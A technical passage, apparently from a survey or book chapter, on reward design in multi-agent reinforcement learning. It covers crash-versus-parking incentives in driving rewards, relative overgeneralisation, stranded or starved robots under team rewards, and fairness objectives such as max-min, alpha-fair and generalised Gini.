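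The same bias can come from the code. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or feedback, notes that many implementations wrongly assign a value of zero to final states. Depending on the sign of the learned reward, this pushes an agent to end episodes early or to prolong them. Two of the tests differ only in whether every step is worth +1 or −1. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early fails the +1 test and does well on the −1 test for the wrong reason.

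### Driving rewards that rank a crash above parking

A designer can look for such faults before training by calculating the returns of a few imagined episodes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published self-driving car rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They surveyed 19 publications and studied ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked.

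A second test asks how much risk a reward tolerates. If G is the return and q the chance of completing the trip, driving and staying parked break even when

G(parked) = q G(success) + (1 − q) G(crash).

Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with accident figures. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

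These results were calculated from the reward formulas with γ = 1 and don't show how the trained cars drove. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game. The research teams may also have fixed the worst effects by hand, since all eight that described their design process said they had adjusted the reward until the car behaved acceptably. Those adjustments give little assurance that the car would behave acceptably in conditions the teams didn't try.

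The robots in the passage also fail the first test. With B = 5 and p = 1, a robot that crashes at step 5 has a return of −1.5, while one that stays parked for 50 steps has −5. Raising p to 10 makes crashing score lower than parking. But if a successful trip takes ten steps, the break-even success rate is only 38%, so a robot that crashes on 60% of its trips still scores higher on average than a parked one. Raising the break-even rate to 99% takes a p of about 896.

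A penalty that large can stop an inexperienced agent from moving at all, because it correctly learns that it can't yet drive well enough. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves. *RLVP* (2026), a study of penalties for undesirable steps, reports a more extreme case. When training used only the penalty and no outcome reward, task success fell to zero under every random seed.

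### Penalties for failed coordination

In a team, an action can be right and still bring a penalty because a partner did not make the matching move. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this in a game for two players who choose at the same time and receive the same payoff:

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 10 | 0 | k |
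| a₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a₂ | k | 0 | 10 |

The number k is zero or negative. The best outcomes are a₀ with b₀ and a₂ with b₂, which pay 10 each. But at the start of training, the second player chooses more or less at random. The first player then averages (10 + k)/3 from a₀ or a₂ and 2/3 from the safe action, a₁, so a₁ looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100 the averages are −30 and 0.67. The same is true for the second player, and once both favour the safe action, neither gains by switching alone.

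Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. Each agent judges an action by its average result with partners who are still playing badly. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the chance of reaching one of the two best outcomes fell as the penalty grew. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran nine modern algorithms on 25 rounds of the game, where the best possible score is 250. All nine scored about 250 when k was 0. When k was −25, −50, −75 or −100, they all scored about 50, which is the score for always playing safe.

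The agents miss the best outcomes because they learn separately. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a central controller that picks both actions gets the 10 immediately. Separate learners can be misled even without an explicit penalty. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) analyses two agents that can each stay put for a safe reward of 1, or leave and earn nothing until the other follows, after which both can reach a better state. If each leaves with probability 0.01, one leaves alone on about one try in fifty, and both leave together on one in 10,000. The loss from leaving alone therefore dominates the learning signal, and the paper proves that agents that start close enough to the safe policy settle on it permanently.

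Larger tasks show the same pattern. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a version of Level-Based Foraging in which two agents receive a reward of 1 for picking up food together and a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt. The expected reward for an attempt is positive only if the partner joins in more than 37.5% of the time, and a partner choosing at random among five actions does so 20% of the time. MAPPO and six other established algorithms did not achieve returns significantly above zero. In a comparable two-agent task without the penalty, Papoudakis and colleagues had found that MAPPO and most of the other algorithms they tested collected all the food.

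The remedies make agents more optimistic about their partners. Claus and Boutilier tried rating each action by its best possible result, as if the partner would always cooperate. This did poorly in their game because two outcomes were equally good and each player could aim for a different one. They solved that problem, at least with k = −10, by weighting the best result according to how likely the partner was to make the matching move.

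Christianos and colleagues built the optimistic assumption into Pareto-AC, an actor-critic method whose critic is trained as if the other agents will choose whatever is best for the team. Pareto-AC reached the best outcome in every matrix game they tried and learned the penalised foraging task. However, it has to evaluate every combination of the other agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Their approximation for larger teams did less well.

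*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much simpler change to MAPPO, in which the agent learns only from actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. This raised the score in the penalty game from 50 to the maximum of 250 at every penalty from −25 to −100. In a related game with a best payoff of 11, a safe payoff of 7 and penalties of −30, the score rose from 175 to the maximum of 275. Two methods that only encouraged more exploration stayed at 50 in the first game and 175 in the second. Across 19 larger tasks, the optimistic version beat strong alternatives on 13 and matched them on the rest.

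An optimistic agent that ignores bad results also discards penalties it deserves, and Zhao and colleagues link this to slower early learning in their simulated-robot tasks. If rewards are partly random, the agent can also mistake a lucky result for a good action.

Christianos and colleagues report that ordinary MAPPO found the best outcome in the penalty game at k = −100, but the other two studies report that it failed. Evidently, the result can depend on details of the training set-up as well as on the size of the penalty.

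Changing the reward during training is another option. *CURO* (Shi and Liu, 2022) first trains agents on versions of the task with an altered reward, then transfers what they learned to the task with its original reward. This let three existing algorithms overcome severe relative overgeneralisation. The approach resembles the advice to raise a car's collision penalty gradually.

Some coordination penalties do not cause this harm. In *Coordination Matters* (2026), five agents divided 12 tasks, with a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost out when several chose the same task. Conflicts fell by 22.4%, 11.7% or 3.8%, depending on the algorithm, and the task return changed by less than 0.4%. An agent could avoid this penalty by choosing another task, so it did not have to give up cooperating. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), Overcooked chefs trained with penalties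 on certain states worked better with unfamiliar partners than chefs trained without the penalties, though very large penalties made the results worse again.

### Sizing penalties and handling exits

For the robots in the passage, the most direct fix is to ensure that a crash doesn't spare a robot any step penalties. A robot that crashes at step t of an episode with H steps loses p plus 0.1(H − t), where the second term is the step penalties it would have received by waiting to the end. The third robot then loses 6 instead of 1.1 by crashing at step 1, and the fleet's total falls from 6.9 to 2, below the 6 for taking turns. A fixed crash penalty of at least 4.9 also makes crashing no better than waiting. Neither fix helps if B is below 2, because the fleet then scores more by leaving the third robot stuck at the entrance, without any crash.

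Ending the whole episode when one robot crashes gives a fleet that is still learning an even stronger incentive to crash early. Three robots that wander for 50 steps lose a total of 15 in reward, but they lose only 1.3 if a crash at step 1 ends the episode for all of them.

With a team reward, the designer also has to decide whether a removed robot keeps receiving it. If it does, training credits the crash at step 1 with the bonuses that the other two robots collect at step 10. If the robot's record stops at the crash, training credits the crash with only the penalty.

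When success requires a joint attempt, the penalty for failure should start small enough that trying is worthwhile at the partners' current level of skill. In the foraging task, if a partner joins in 20% of the time, the penalty should start below 0.25 instead of at 0.6. It can rise once the agents have learned to act together.

*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains simulated pedestrians to save energy. If walking to the goal takes more energy than standing still until time runs out, standing still can be the best policy. Longer episodes would fix this but slow down training, so the paper adds a final penalty for pedestrians that have not arrived. One version bases the penalty on the pedestrian's average speed towards its goal, and treats any speed below 0.1 metres per second as 0.1. Without that floor, a pedestrian that had barely moved would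 receive a very large penalty, and one that had walked away from its goal would receive a reward.

The critic must also handle time-outs correctly. If the 50-step limit is a real deadline, the value after the last step should be zero because nothing follows, and the robots need the remaining time as an input. If the limit only keeps training episodes short, the update at step 50 should still include γV(s′), the critic's discounted estimate of later rewards. Otherwise the robots learn as if penalties stopped at step 50, even though they would continue in use.

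## Completion rewards and the incentive to strand one agent

A fleet can earn a higher total reward by stranding one of its robots, even if no robot ever crashes. In the passage example, two robots can rush through while the third waits at the entrance until time runs out. This lowers the fleet's total from 21 to 13 with the arrival bonus of B = 10 used at the start, but raises it if the bonus is small enough.

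### The stranding condition

As before, each robot loses 0.1 per step until it arrives, the episode lasts 50 steps and γ = 1. The fleet's totals are:

- all take turns and arrive at step 30: 3(B − 3) = 3B − 9
- two arrive at step 10 and the third never does: 2(B − 1) − 5 = 2B − 7

Stranding the third robot gives the higher total when B is below 2. With B = 1, the fleet scores −5 by stranding it and −6 by taking turns. In that case, if the robots learn from a team reward, more effective training makes them more likely to strand the third robot.

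The threshold of 2 is the difference between two amounts. Letting the third robot through delays each of the others by 20 steps, which costs the fleet 4. It also spares the third robot 20 steps of waiting, which is worth 2. The bonus has to make up the rest. In general, let c be the step penalty, H the length of the episode, T the step at which the rescued agent arrives, and D the delay its rescue causes, added up over all the other agents. Stranding gives the higher total when

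B + c(H − T) < cD.

The fleet earns more total reward by stranding an agent when that agent's completion bonus, plus the step penalties it would avoid by finishing, is less than the reward the other agents would lose by being delayed.

With ten other robots held up instead of two, B would have to exceed 18 to make the rescue worthwhile. A longer episode lowers this threshold because a stranded robot accumulates more penalties. With two other robots and a limit of 70 steps, any positive bonus is enough, while a limit of 35 steps raises the threshold to 3.5. A designer who shortens episodes to speed up training therefore also reduces the total penalty for leaving a robot behind. Discounting also reduces this total. An endless penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 10 when γ = 0.99 but only 2 when γ = 0.95.

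A reward based on a planner's objective, such as minimising total travel time, can fail to enforce the requirement that every agent arrives. Phan, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based curricula for multi-agent path finding via reinforcement learning*, give each agent +1 when it reaches its goal, 0 while it stays there and −1 at every other step. Without discounting (γ = 1), maximising the summed reward is the same as minimising total travel time if every agent arrives. But an agent that never arrives loses only 1 per step up to the time limit, which is 256 steps in their training.

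Under this reward, an agent that arrives at step 30 has a return of −28 and one that never arrives has −256, so getting it there adds 228 to the team's total. In the teams of eight that Phan and colleagues trained, stranding one agent gives the higher total if rescuing it delays each of the other seven by 33 steps or more. The long time limit makes this unlikely but does not rule it out. These results, like the figures for the passage, are calculated from the reward formula and were not observed in trained agents.

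Individual rewards can also leave the third robot behind, but for a different reason. Each of the two robots in front earns B − 1 by rushing and B − 3 by taking turns, so rushing earns it 2 more whatever the bonus B is.

| Arrival bonus | Best for the fleet's total | Best for each robot in front |
|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | Strand the third robot (−5 against −6) | Rush (0 against −2) |
| B = 10 | Take turns (21 against 13) | Rush (9 against 7) |

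Raising the arrival bonus therefore prevents stranding under a team reward and does nothing to prevent it under individual rewards.

### A bonus for finishing together

Suppose the fleet also receives a single completion bonus K if all three robots arrive. Taking turns now scores 3B − 9 + K, while stranding still scores 2B − 7, so stranding scores higher only when B + K is below 2. With B = 1 and K = 10, the fleet scores 4 by taking turns and −5 by stranding.

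Under a team reward, a designer could get the same result by raising B. The completion bonus K is more useful with individual rewards, where raising B doesn't help. If each robot receives a third of K, a robot in front gets B − 3 + K/3 when all take turns, which is more than the B − 1 for rushing once K exceeds 6. But if it expects another robot to push ahead and spoil the bonus, it does better to rush, like the players in the penalty game who chose the safe action because they could not rely on their partner.

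Some designs use only the completion bonus, with no individual bonus or step penalty. The robots in front then have no reason to arrive before the last one, because the fleet receives nothing until the last robot arrives. With discounting, the bonus is worth more the sooner that happens, so the best plan has the shortest makespan.

The completion bonus works less well if one robot is unreliable. Suppose the other two wait, but the third gets through with probability q and otherwise stays stuck until step 50. Waiting then has the higher expected total only if

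q(B + K + 2) > 4.

When the third robot always gets through, B + K has to exceed 2, as before. The threshold rises to 6 when the robot gets through half the time, 38 at 10% and 398 at 1%. At 1%, the fleet would earn the bonus only once in 100 attempts, even if the other two robots waited every time. The bonus also becomes rare in large fleets, even when each robot is fairly reliable. If every robot has an independent 90% chance of arriving, a fleet of three earns the bonus 73% of the time, a fleet of ten 35% and a fleet of 50 about 0.5%.

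Once the fleet can no longer earn the completion bonus K, the bonus gives no reason to help anyone. If the third robot breaks down at step 5, the other two face the same rewards as they would without K. If one of them then needs help from the other, the only gains from helping are that robot's bonus B and the step penalties it avoids by finishing. If K is the whole reward, the reward is the same whether or not the other two arrive. In the strictest version of the Connector puzzle, a team that has connected every agent but one earns 0, the same as a team that has connected none. Keeping a modest individual bonus alongside K avoids this.

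### Agents that park on their goals

In path-finding experiments, an agent can keep others from finishing by staying at its own goal. Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) describe this problem in *PRIMAL*, an early and influential system for training path-finding agents. When each agent learned a purely selfish policy, it moved to its goal as fast as possible and then never left, even if it was blocking the way. Moving aside would have ended the episode earlier and given every agent a higher reward.

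The reward they settled on includes a large completion bonus:

| Event | Reward to the agent |
|---|---|
| Moving one cell | −0.3 |
| Waiting away from its goal | −0.5 |
| Waiting on its goal | 0 |
| Colliding with another agent | −2 |
| All agents on their goals at once | +20 |

The discount factor was 0.95, so a bonus of 20 that is 60 steps away is worth only about 0.9. Stepping aside and coming back takes at least a few moves, and four moves incur about 1.1 in penalties. The agent therefore does better to stay parked if the last agent still has a long way to go, even if its own move would make the bonus possible.

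Sartoretti and colleagues briefly tried giving joint rewards to agents that could see each other, noticed no difference in behaviour and dropped the idea. They then added a blocking penalty of 2 for an agent that stays on its goal while preventing another from reaching its own. A path planner computes the other agent's shortest route with and without the parked agent. If removing the parked agent shortens the route by more than 10 steps, that agent counts as blocking. Unlike the distant bonus, the penalty comes immediately, so discounting does not shrink it.

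The penalty was one of three measures. The second was to have the agents imitate, in about half of the training episodes, a central planner that could see the whole map. The third was to train mostly on small, crowded maps, so that agents often got in each other's way. Leaving out any one of the three gave worse results.

The trained policy handled up to 1,024 agents on a large map without obstacles, but on a small map full of obstacles it began to struggle with more than eight. When a run failed, most agents had usually reached their goals quickly and a few had not arrived. The experiment doesn't show that the reward caused this. Each agent saw only a 10-by-10 area around itself, and many of the hard cases required several agents to coordinate over longer distances.

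Phan and colleagues later used five small two-agent puzzles to test how well agents had learned to make way for each other. They compared their own agents with agents trained on PRIMAL's reward but without the imitation learning. In three of the puzzles, the agents had to swap places, take turns at a bottleneck or use an alcove to pass, and every method succeeded in at least 65% of attempts. In the other two, one agent was in the way at or near a goal, so one of them had to yield or take a detour. Every method succeeded in fewer than half of the attempts at these, including the one trained with the blocking penalty.

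Phan and colleagues attribute their agents' failures to their training method. Training began with goals close to the starting positions and moved the goals further away as the agents improved. The agents learned to stay near their goals after reaching them, which is a problem when the solution requires leaving. The success rate counts only attempts in which both agents arrived, so it doesn't measure how often one agent arrived and the other was blocked from its goal.

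On maps with mazes and rooms, no method brought more than a quarter of the agents to their goals on average. On more open maps, Phan and colleagues' agents, trained with a much simpler reward formula, did better than those trained on PRIMAL's reward. But their training schedule and type of critic also differed, so the comparison does not show which reward is better.

### A warehouse reward for arriving together

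In his doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) studied warehouse robots that can deadlock, each waiting for another to move. His reward gives a robot 0.5 the first time it reaches its goal and 1 more when all robots are on their goals at the same time. It subtracts 1 for each collision the robot is involved in and has no step penalty. An episode ends when all robots are on their goals or after 100 steps.

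With this reward, each robot in the passage example would individually do better by waiting. Under Müller's discount factor of 0.99, a robot that rushes through and leaves the third robot behind gets 0.5 at step 10, worth 0.45 at the start. A robot that takes turns gets 1.5 at step 30, worth 1.11. A parked robot also loses nothing by moving aside temporarily, since it keeps its 0.5 and there is no penalty for time away from the goal. PRIMAL's reward deducted 0.3 for each such move.

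Müller trained teams of four robots with PPO and with IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the environment in parallel. He then compared these teams with two conventional planners on 100 random sets of starts and goals in each layout. A multi-agent version of A* let robots react to each other along the way, while conflict-based search worked out all the paths in advance. A run counted as a success only if all four robots arrived.

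| Layout | PPO | IMPALA | Multi-agent A* | Conflict-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves in blocks | 96% | 90% | 100% | 83% |
| Blocks with dead ends | 100% | 88% | 23% | 33% |
| Fishbone aisles | 94% | 98% | 44% | 80% |
| Production hall | 97% | 93% | 34% | 77% |

The planners had one minute per problem, so their low scores partly reflect the time limit. When conflict-based search found a solution, it was usually shorter. In the block layout, its median was 18 steps, compared with 22.5 for PPO.

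These results are good for a reward that depends so heavily on every agent arriving, but the bonus was hard to reach at first. In the production hall, the best PPO set-up still averaged a negative team reward after 2 million training steps, and most episodes ran almost to the limit. Müller achieved the 97% later, after giving the network a memory and training it for longer.

Müller also tested the policies trained with four robots on larger fleets. In the block layout, PPO's success rate stayed high with up to eight robots, then declined, and was zero with more than 17. The success rate doesn't distinguish a run that failed because one of 12 robots was stranded from a run in which all 12 were stuck. Müller did not train the robots without the bonus for arriving together, so his results show that a reward of this kind can work but not how much the bonus contributed.

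### Rewarding the progress of the slowest agent

A completion bonus gives no feedback until the last agent arrives. Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a team reward that responds earlier. They trained two drones to fly through mazes, with individual rewards for each drone's own progress and a shared reward at every step:

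c₁ · min(p₁, p₂) − c₂δ − c₃ΔT/T + event bonuses

Here p₁ and p₂ are each drone's progress towards its goal, from 0 to 1; δ is the gap in distance between the drones; and ΔT is the difference between their arrival times, divided by the episode length T. The event bonuses include one for both drones arriving, and the c's are weights.

The first term depends only on the drone that is further behind. If the drones have progressed to 0.9 and 0.2, the term is worth 0.2c₁ per step. It stays at 0.2c₁ if the leader reaches its goal, but rises to 0.3c₁ if the trailing drone advances to 0.3. This gives the team a reason to help the trailing drone long before both can finish.

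The leader can improve the term for the gap in arrival times by slowing down, which does not get the other drone to its goal any sooner. The first term rewards the level of progress at every step instead of the increase, so two drones hovering just short of their goals would keep receiving almost the full c₁. This is the kind of positive circuit that Knox and Stone described. The arrival bonus has to exceed what the drones would receive by hovering, although the individual rewards also discourage hovering by penalizing the remaining distance.

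Su and Aouf also stored runs in which both drones arrived and trained the drones to imitate them. They gave a third as much weight to runs in which only one drone arrived. Without the stored runs, the rate at which both drones arrived stayed near zero for about the first 800 training episodes.

In a maze the drones had not seen in training, both arrived in 15 of 20 test flights, compared with 6 of 20 for drones trained with MAPPO. The full system differed from MAPPO in several ways, including its network and a routine that steered drones out of dead ends. Su and Aouf did not test it without the slowest-drone term, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

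In another of their tests, one drone was often left behind, even though the training reward had favoured the slower drone throughout. This test replaced the part of the network that adapts to walls, dead ends and open areas with a simpler version. In the new maze, the first drone reached its goal in 14 of 20 flights, but both drones did so in only five, so the first arrived without the second in nine. The second drone was on average 31.5 metres from its goal when the flight ended. It probably could not find its way through an unfamiliar maze, and favouring it in the reward does not guarantee that it learns this skill.

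### One agent goes straight, the other gives way

Agents with equal abilities and the same reward formula can still end up in unequal roles. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. The agents either met head-on or crossed paths at right angles. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far edge, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every step before it arrived.

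One agent learned to go straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside when they met head-on and to wait when their paths crossed. Chance determined which agent took which role. The agent that first discovered the reward at the far edge then shortened its route, and the other had to learn to avoid the first.

The payoffs explain why neither changes its behaviour. Let s be the return for crossing in a straight line, a the return for giving way, and d the return after a collision, with s greater than a and a greater than d:

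| | Second agent goes straight | Second agent gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First agent goes straight | d, d | s, a |
| First agent gives way | a, s | a, a |

If the first agent goes straight, the second gets a payoff of *a* by giving way and *d* by going straight, so it gives way. The first then gains nothing by switching. Biologists call this pattern the hawk-dove game, in which an aggressive strategy does well against a peaceful one but badly against itself.

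Both agents still reached their targets, so neither was stranded. This was also the best outcome for the pair, because their total of s + a is more than the 2a they would get if both gave way. A team reward would therefore also favour letting one agent go straight, but which one did so would no longer affect either agent's reward.

The same payoffs can lead to stranding when the path stays busy. The second agent keeps giving way as long as waiting is better than a collision, even if it never reaches its target. In the passage example, a robot that waits for all 50 steps has a return of −5. If the collision penalty is 10, the robot does better to wait until the end than to force its way in, and a larger penalty strengthens this incentive. This follows from the payoffs, but Reddi and Vinnicombe did not test such a case.

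### Fleets whose work never ends

In many fleets, each agent gets a new task as soon as it finishes one. Path-finding researchers call this the lifelong version of the problem. Wang and colleagues explain that its usual objective is to complete as many tasks as possible within a given time. The agents are never all finished, so a designer can't simply add a completion bonus. An agent that rarely or never completes a task while the others carry on is said to starve.

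A similar stranding condition applies when robots make repeated deliveries. Suppose two robots each make a delivery every five steps, and the third needs both to stop for 20 steps so that it can make one delivery through the passage. Letting it through gains the fleet one delivery and loses eight. If the reward is the number of deliveries, the best plan never lets the third robot through, however long the fleet operates.

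Starvation occurs in trained agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) tested learned policies with 10,000 agents on maps that included Berlin and Paris. Training had rewarded the total number of completed tasks, with no term for fairness. Some agents completed no tasks during the test. Most of these kept moving without reaching their goals, and their median longest stop was 32 steps in Berlin and 15 in Paris, so an operator who looked only for stationary robots could miss many of them.

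The paper also compares the number of tasks each agent completed with the number it could have completed alone on the map, always taking the shortest path. This helps to distinguish an agent held up by others from one whose goals were far apart. It does not show that the fleet completed more tasks because some agents starved, since the policy may have starved them without benefiting the rest. To find out, researchers would have to give the starved agents priority and see whether the total number of completed tasks fell.

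Starving one agent can also reduce the total number of tasks completed. *Transient Multi-Agent Path Finding for Lifelong Navigation in Dense Environments* (2024) gives an example with two agents controlled by a conventional planner instead of a learned policy. One agent reaches its target every two steps and receives a new one. Each time, the planner sends the other agent back the way it came to clear the first agent's path, so the second agent never arrives. Conventional planners completed 250 tasks. Versions designed for continually changing targets moved both agents around in the same direction and completed 499, almost twice as many.

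The same calculation applies outside warehouses. A ride-hailing company might train its fleet to maximise total fares. If a trip to the outskirts brings in 15 dollars and takes an hour in which the driver could have earned 30 in the centre, the fleet earns more by never accepting that passenger. Similarly, a traffic light controller could be rewarded for each car that gets through. If changing the lights for one car on a side road means that five fewer get through on the main road, the controller earns more reward by keeping that car waiting until enough others have joined it. Both examples are hypothetical.

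A penalty for waiting time is better for the car on the side road, but how much depends on the discount factor. Suppose the light is penalized 1 for every second each car waits, and letting the side road go holds up five cars for 10 seconds. With γ = 0.99 per second, the total discounted penalty is about 48 for delaying the five cars and 100 for leaving the single car waiting forever, so the light changes. With γ = 0.95, the penalties are about 40 and 20, so the light never changes for the single car.

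## Objectives that protect the worst-off agent

A designer can keep each agent's individual reward but combine the returns in some way other than adding them up. In the passage example with an arrival bonus of B = 1, each robot's return is −2 if all three take turns, while stranding the third gives returns of 0, 0 and −5. Taking turns has a lower sum than stranding (−6 versus −5) but a higher minimum (−2 versus −5).

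### Alternatives to the sum

The max-min objective selects the joint policy whose lowest individual return is highest. In the passage example, it selects taking turns for any positive bonus B, because the lowest return is B − 3 when the robots take turns and −5 when they strand one. Maximizing the sum of returns selects taking turns only if the bonus is above 2.

Proportional fairness is a compromise between maximising the sum of the agents' returns and maximising the lowest return. It maximises the sum of the returns' logarithms, log J₁ + … + log Jₙ, which is equivalent to maximising their product. Raising one agent's return from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as raising another's from 10 to 20. The idea comes from telecommunications, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) explains.

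Logarithms are defined only for positive numbers, and step penalties often make returns negative. A designer can add a constant to every return, but the choice of constant can change the result. With 6 added, the robots' returns are 4, 4 and 4 for taking turns and 6, 6 and 1 for stranding. The products are 64 and 36, so taking turns scores higher. With 12 added, the products are 1,000 and 1,008, so stranding scores higher. The ranking reverses at a constant of about 11.3 because a larger constant makes the third robot's loss smaller in proportion to its return.

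The α-fair objective covers the whole range from the sum to the minimum. It adds up Uα(Jᵢ) over all agents, where

Uα(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log x if α = 1.

With α = 0, this objective is the plain sum, and as α grows it approaches max-min. If the designer adds 6 to the robots' returns, taking turns scores highest when α is above about 0.37.

The generalised Gini objective also works with negative returns. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. The table uses weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

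| Objective | All take turns | Third robot stranded | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6 | −5 | Stranding |
| Minimum | −2 | −5 | Taking turns |
| Product, after adding 6 | 64 | 36 | Taking turns |
| Product, after adding 12 | 1,000 | 1,008 | Stranding |
| Generalised Gini | −1.75 | −2.5 | Taking turns |

Researchers usually apply these formulas to each agent's average return over many episodes, as *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. Averaging first can hide harm within an episode. Suppose the robots start in random positions and the fleet always strands whichever one starts furthest from the passage. Each robot then averages −5/3, or about −1.67, which is better than the −2 for taking turns. Max-min over averages therefore favours stranding, provided that a different robot is stranded each time. Taking the minimum within each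 episode and then averaging favours taking turns, which scores −2 against −5 for stranding. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) mentions a method that likewise applies the fairness formula before averaging. Rotating who is stranded may be acceptable for delivery robots that share a week's work, but not for patients who each need one delivery.

With individual rewards, none of these objectives helps the third robot unless the robots in front also learn from the others' returns. Xu and colleagues calculate how much weight the others' returns need in two-player games. Suppose two players each earn 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 1. If each player maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus w times the logarithm of the other's, cooperation is stable once w reaches log(5/4) / log(4/1), or about 0.16. With plain payoffs,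 w would have to reach 1/3. The logarithm lowers the threshold because it gives more weight to the cooperating player's fall from 4 to 1.

### Pursuers with fixed roles

Identical agents can also end up in unequal roles under a team reward. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader. The reward was 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step. The evader moved at a speed of 1.0, while the pursuers' speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 during training. Speed represented skill, since slower pursuers can catch the evader only by working together.

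Pursuers with a team reward maintained their success rate at speeds as low as 0.5. When only the pursuer that made the capture received a reward, success fell quickly at speeds of 1.0 and below. But the successful teams divided the work unevenly. Two pursuers drove the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The pursuers developed these roles during training, without anyone assigning them.

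Grupen and colleagues measure this inequality by the mutual information I(R; Z) between the reward R credited to an agent and the agent's identity Z. It is zero if a pursuer's identity does not help predict its share of the captures. The pursuers all received the same team reward, so the inequality did not disadvantage the two in supporting roles. It would matter if a role itself benefited or harmed the agent, for example if supporting drones wore out faster.

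Their first remedy, Fair-E, gives all pursuers the same policy network. If two pursuers swap positions, they also swap actions, a property called equivariance. Grupen and colleagues prove that this makes I(R; Z) zero if the agents are identical and equally likely to start in each position. But the shared network also prevents the pursuers from dividing up roles, and their success rate fell steeply at speeds below 0.9.

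The softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for acting differently from its teammates in the same state. With λ between 0.1 and 0.5, the pursuers maintained their success rate at speeds as low as about 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With λ = 1, they did worse than under Fair-E.

Fairness reduced the team's performance little or not at all at pursuer speeds down to 0.8, but the loss grew as the pursuers became slower. At low speeds, the pursuers could catch the evader effectively only by dividing up roles.

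A team can have a low I(R; Z) and still perform badly. The measure also fell for ordinary pursuers at low speeds, because they made fewer captures and so had more equal outcomes. It compares agents over many episodes, so a fleet that strands a randomly chosen robot in each one would score as perfectly fair.

### Self-interest first, fairness second

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent two policies, because an agent must learn to collect rewards before it can share them. The self-oriented policy learns to raise the agent's own return. The team-oriented policy learns from a fair objective such as generalised Gini, and takes the self-oriented policy's suggested action and the returns of neighbouring agents as inputs. It can therefore follow the suggestion when the agent is behind its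 neighbours and choose a different action when the agent is ahead.

At the start of training, the agents always use their self-oriented policies. The probability of using them falls steadily and reaches zero halfway through training. After that, the agents use and train only their team-oriented policies.

Zimmer and colleagues tested this in a game called Matthew Effect, in which ten characters of different sizes collect resources. Each resource makes its collector bigger and faster, so early advantages grow. The two-policy design gave a higher total and a more equal distribution than training a single policy directly on the same fair objective. Replacing the trained self-oriented policy with a random one made the results worse, which suggests the gain came from what that policy had learned and not from the extra inputs.

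In a traffic simulation with nine intersections, each controller's reward was the negative of the waiting time at its own intersection. Controllers trained only on this reward did worse overall than lights on an optimised fixed cycle. The two-policy controllers trained with generalised Gini had the lowest waiting times, so here a fair objective also improved the total. The α-fair objective could not be used without changing the reward, because the rewards were negative.

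A fair objective still gives the team a single shared reward, so each agent's contribution remains hard to identify. Difference rewards address this problem.

### Weights that fall as returns rise

The α-fair objective can also be built into the training update itself, as Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) do in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. When judging a joint action, their method estimates how much better or worse it is than usual for each agent, then adds up these estimates with the weights

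1 / (ν + Vᵢ)^α,

where Vᵢ is agent i's expected return and ν is a positive constant. The higher an agent's return, the less its further gains count. In the stranded outcome of the passage example, after adding 6, the returns are 6, 6 and 1. The third robot's weight is then six times that of each other robot with α = 1, and 36 times with α = 2.

Agents have separate policies, unlike the pursuers under Fair-E, so they can take different roles. They update their policies one after another in random order, each accounting for the changes already made in that round. Xu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version with exact values, no round of updates lowers the fair objective. They also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria, although these can be poor, such as always playing safe in the penalty game. The proof assumes positive rewards and agents that see the whole state, whereas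 many robots are trained with step penalties and have limited sensors.

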